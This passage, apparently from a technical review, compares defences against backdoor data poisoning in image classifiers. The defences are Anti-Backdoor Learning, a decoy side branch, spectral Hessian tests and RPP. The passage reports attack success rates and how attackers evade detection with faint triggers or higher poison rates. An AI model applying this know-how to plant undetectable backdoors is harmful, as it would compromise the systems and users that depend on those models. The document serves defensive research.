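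2. Later, the developer trains normally on the remaining images but reverses the training on the ones set aside, which raises the model's error on them. If most of them carry the trigger, the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

The developer doesn't have to find every poisoned image. If CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, the 500 images set aside could all be poisoned, and unlearning this tenth of them may be enough to remove the backdoor. If it contains only 75, at least 425 of the 500 are clean, and the model unlearns correct information. The worst case is a dataset with no poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues (2026), who attached a shallow branch to a deeper network, ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on clean CIFAR-10 data and measured a clean accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training.

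The first stage works less well when the trigger is faint. In the linear model described earlier, halving the trigger's amplitude makes the loss on poisoned images fall about four times more slowly at first, so those images no longer stand out from easy clean ones.

The method also depends on balanced classes. Lin and colleagues found that the share of BadNets images it flagged fell from 86.4% to 23.6% when the target class was twice as large as each of the others, and to zero when it was ten times as large. They report that the method often isolated only two or three poisoned images. A model presumably also learns images of a very common class early, which would fill the shortlist with clean images.

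### An easy branch for the backdoor

The decoy-shortcut defence of Zhu and colleagues also relies on the network learning the backdoor faster than the main task, but it doesn't require identifying the poisoned images. It uses a separate, simple part of the network to learn the backdoor, and the developer deletes that part after training.

The developer first builds a side branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. It has one small convolutional block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution, so a ResNet-18 needs three. Both branches then train together for one epoch on the ordinary loss, and the side branch learns most of the backdoor and a little of the real task.

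From the second epoch on, the two branches no longer count equally. For each image, the main branch's share of the prediction is

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_side)

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of how unsure it is. The less certain branch gets more weight. This lets the main branch relearn the easy clean images that the side branch took first, but it also invites the main branch to learn the poisoned ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore add penalties that push the two branches toward different features and different predictions. They also keep the average features of each class from the previous epoch, hold the side branch to its own earlier averages, and push each branch away from the other's.

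Simpler versions failed. With fixed equal weights, the ASR of BadNets fell to 0%, but clean accuracy was only 82.2%. With 90% of the weight on the main branch, clean accuracy rose to 88.7%, but the ASR rose to 92.3%. Without the penalties, the main branch eventually learned the backdoor too, because the side branch's head start is temporary.

The table compares the two defences on a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues ran both defences, so the older one may not have had its best settings. The default poison rate was 10%, but for SIG and the label-consistent attack they poisoned half of the target class, which is 5% of the training set.

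| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, Anti-Backdoor Learning | ASR, decoy branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 95.8% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| Dynamic (sample-specific) | 95.2% | 94.2% | 0.8% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 64.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 94.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.4% | 41.7% | 0.3% |

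Anti-Backdoor Learning worked well against the fixed visible triggers but failed on the one that changes from image to image. However, its success against a given attack varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100 it cut WaNet's ASR to 1.5% but left SIG's at 97.6%, and on traffic signs it left WaNet's at 76.1%. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 83.7% with Anti-Backdoor Learning and 93.4% with the decoy branch, compared with 94.5% without a defence. The decoy branch lengthened training by only about a quarter.

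### Slow triggers and low poison rates

The decoy branch's nearly perfect results depend on the size of the branch when triggers are learned slowly. Zhu and colleagues varied the size on a small network, WRN-16-1, for which their rule prescribes two blocks. The ASR of WaNet was 1.3% with two blocks, 81.7% with one and 80.4% with three. With two blocks but no attention layer, which helps the branch focus on part of the picture, it was 81.4%. Dynamic behaved in the same way. The ASR of BadNets and Blend stayed at or below 0.01% in every version.

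A branch that is too simple cannot learn a complicated trigger early enough. One that is too capable also becomes confident in its predictions generally, so the weighting rule keeps sending the poisoned images to the main branch. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the branch when a new attack appears. But a developer who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't tell that the branch is the wrong size. The rule for choosing the size did work unchanged on three convolutional networks.

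High poison rates help this defence because the side branch learns faster when more images are poisoned. Zhu and colleagues tested rates up to 50%, and in most cases the ASR stayed near zero. But clean accuracy dropped for WaNet at rates above 30% and for Dynamic above 40%. These attacks also use noise images, so at a 50% poison rate only 30% to 40% of the training set was unaltered.

At the lowest rate, 1%, the backdoor still failed, but clean accuracy was somewhat lower for BadNets and Blend. Zhu and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to distinguish from natural features that are easy to learn, so the side branch also learns part of the real task, which is lost when the developer deletes the branch. This confusion may grow as poisoned images become rarer or triggers fainter, and the tests don't cover the attacks that use the fewest poisoned images. A rate of 1% on CIFAR-10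 is 500 images, while earlier sections described attacks that worked with 75 to 300. Zhu and colleagues also skipped SIG and the label-consistent attack at the lowest rate, because their ASRs were only 48.2% and 1.8% with 10% of the target class poisoned.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to make the trigger slow to learn. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by optimising a separate perturbation for each poisoned image, at most 8 levels out of 255, that kept a stand-in network unsure of its answer. The ASR was 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it. They found that the perturbations lost their effect on a newly trained network, so the test is better evidence of how badly this optimisation transferred than of how the defence handles slow triggers in general.

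### A conspicuous patch that blends in

Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Hide and Seek*, studied training through the information bottleneck and ranked attacks by how much they disturb the training dynamics. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For each class, they tracked how much information the last hidden layer keeps about the input image during training, and how much it carries about the model's own prediction.

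Their stealth score is the average gap between the target class and the other classes on these two values. The average covers four phases of training and the clean, poisoned and combined images of the target class. A lower score means a stealthier attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, high poison rate | CIFAR-10, 1% | House numbers, high poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
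| WaNet warp | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend overlay | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Label-consistent | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.493 |

The high rate is 10% for the first three attacks and 2.5% for the label-consistent one. On CIFAR-10, the visible patch had the lowest score of the six attacks tested at the high rate. FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies and has a PSNR above 40 decibels, had the highest, 0.550. Liu and colleagues explain that a patch leaves the rest of the photograph intact, so the network continues to encode the pictured object as well as the trigger. An overlay degrades the whole picture. The network soon discards what is left of it and keeps only the trigger, and the information about the input falls almost to zero.

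The patch's advantage shrinks at lower poisoning rates. At 1%, all four scores lie between 0.465 and 0.540, and the label-consistent attack scores slightly higher than BadNets with the same number of poisoned images. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the ranking at that rate may not be meaningful.

Other tests can still detect an attack with a low score. In Liu and colleagues' plots of the hidden layer, the BadNets images quickly form a separate cluster, while the warped images at first mix with the clean ones. This agrees with the detection table above, where activation clustering found 97.8% of the BadNets images and 23.1% of the warped ones. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring mutual information during training but did not build a detector that does so. Their result is good evidence that a trigger's visibility to people differs from how much it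 disturbs training, but much weaker evidence that BadNets is hard to detect.

### Attack success without a spectral trace

Some tests look for a backdoor by measuring how sharply the model reacts to small changes in its input. They use the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A backdoor can add one unusually large eigenvalue (a spike), whose eigenvector points in the direction of the trigger.

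In the linear model, the trigger's effect on the score is e = a·v, where a is the trigger's amplitude and v is the classifier's weight on the trigger pattern. The curvature along the pattern is proportional to v² = (e/a)², so at a fixed amplitude the spike grows with the square of the effect. A backdoor at a tenth of its final strength has a hundredth of its final spike. For the same effect, halving the amplitude makes the spike four times larger, so in this simple case a faint trigger is easier to find than a high-amplitude one.

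*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (ICML 2026) proves the quadratic relation for kernel regression, an exact model of very wide networks, in the case where the poisoned images have wrong labels and lie close together. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the corresponding lag, with the attack working before the spike becomes visible.

For nonlinear kernels, the relation can fail completely. The paper identifies a "near-clone" regime in which the attack keeps its strength while the curvature it causes vanishes, so no test of this spectrum can detect it. For example, a bell-shaped similarity curve is flat at its top, so an input that nearly coincides with a poisoned example can receive that example's label even though small changes to the input barely affect the prediction.

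The proof rules out detection by one family of tests, but other tests, such as a check of the labels, might still find the same poison. The paper proposes penalising the model during training for reacting strongly to small input changes. This suppresses the poison, especially together with data augmentation, but it also somewhat reduces the model's ability to fit the ordinary data.

### RPP and its norm bound

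Randomized probability perturbation (RPP) is based on the assumption that noise changes a model's prediction less on a triggered image than on a clean one, because the trigger keeps the prediction stable.

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect dataset.
2. Make three noisy copies of each image and average the largest change in any class probability. This average is the image's score.
3. Compute the same scores for 100 images known to be clean, and set the threshold near the lowest 5% of them.
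4. Flag every image in the dataset whose score is at or below the threshold.

The method comes with a theorem. Let σ be the size of the noise, p the probability that the model gives the target class to the triggered image, and q an upper limit on the probability that it gives the target class to the same image with noise but no trigger. Let ζ be an upper limit on the triggered image's score, which Lin and colleagues estimate by the threshold. The theorem guarantees detection if the trigger's L2 norm a satisfies

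a ≥ σ · [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With the illustrative values σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the norm has to be at least 1.8.

The published proof does not establish this guarantee. It shows that when a trigger's norm is small compared with the noise, a noisy triggered image looks much like a noisy clean one, so the model's confidence in the target must fall and the score must be high. Any trigger with a score of ζ or less therefore has a norm above the bound. But the proof does not rule out a trigger above the bound that also has a high score and escapes detection. A developer also couldn't check the condition for a given image, since that requires knowing the trigger and the target class.

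The experiments are therefore better evidence than the certificate. For BadNets triggers with a norm of at least 0.8, RPP flagged 90.4% to 99.9% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% to 96.7% on ten ImageNet classes. These ranges cover balanced datasets and ones where the largest class is up to 200 times the size of the smallest.

With 100 calibration images and a 5% setting, the expected false alarm rate is in theory at most about 6%, but on balanced CIFAR-10 it reached 16.2% for the clean-label attack Sleeper Agent and 19.6% for Narcissus. One possible reason is that the preliminary model has trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images, so its predictions are more stable on the inspected images. If 150 of the 50,000 images carried a warp, RPP would flag about 141 of them and 3,240 clean images at the measured rates. Discarding everything flagged would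 leave about nine warped images, probably far too few to plant that backdoor.

### How much room is left below the bound

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to changing every value by less than 4 levels out of 255. Most triggers in the studies above have much larger norms. The WaNet warp on Tiny-ImageNet has about six times that norm, so a trigger can be far above the limit and still be very hard for people to see.

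Lin and colleagues argue that smaller triggers hardly matter because they don't work. They tested nine attacks with trigger norms below 0.8 on MNIST at a poison rate of 0.3%. The table shows five.

| Attack, norm below 0.8 | ASR, balanced classes | ASR, largest class 200 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.8% | 21.8% |
| Blend | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| ISSBA | 30.2% | 53.3% |
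| WaNet | 35.8% | 55.1% |

The attacks lost most of their success on balanced data. Lin and colleagues consider a defence unnecessary when the attack success rate is below 50%, but that threshold is too lenient if the attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time. Turner and colleagues did this successfully once the success rate of their faint pattern passed 20%.

That faint pattern is also below the limit. Changing the 108 values in four 3-by-3 corners by 16 levels each gives a norm of about 0.65. The attack worked on CIFAR-10 with 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The norm excludes the distortions that Turner and colleagues also applied to these images, because they are not part of the trigger. Lin and colleagues did not test RPP on this attack, so it is unknown whether RPP would detect these images.

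An attacker can also compensate for a small trigger norm by poisoning more data, as the linear model predicts. Lin and colleagues simulated this with BadNets triggers whose norms were below 0.8. Raising the poison rate to 10% brought the ASR back above 90%. RPP still flagged 99.7% of the poisoned images in balanced data, with 15.9% false alarms, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. The inequality in the proof implies that RPP can catch triggers with such small norms only if noise alone also often pushes clean images into the target class, and an attacker or a different network might change that tendency.

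RPP also needs a preliminary model that has learned the backdoor. On balanced CIFAR-10 with BadNets, it flagged 88.1% of the poisoned images after 20 epochs, when the ASR was 82.9%, and 98.5% after 100 epochs. If a trigger is learned slowly, RPP could therefore miss the poisoned images after a short preliminary run, and a model trained for longer on the same dataset could still learn the backdoor.

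### Poisoning too much

Attackers tend to use more poison when the trigger is faint, so the effect of the poison rate on defences matters as much as the effect of the trigger. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues found that against some defences the ASR rises with the poison rate and then drops, because a larger group of poisoned images differs more clearly from the clean ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning and the decoy branch both rely on this difference, so more poison gives them more evidence to use.

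*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a trade-off between robustness and detectability. If an attacker poisons too few images, the backdoor fails or the developer can easily remove it by repairing the model with a little trusted data. Poisoning more images lets the backdoor survive such repairs, but past some point it also lets the developer recognise the model as poisoned. The attacker has to stay between these two limits without knowing which defence the developer will use.

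A fainter trigger raises the minimum amount of poison an attack needs. Whether it also raises the maximum the attacker can add without being detected depends on the test. Activation clustering missed most of the warped images it would have caught if they had carried a patch instead, which lets the attacker add more poison. RPP detected warps and patches about equally often, so extra poison gains the attacker little against that test.
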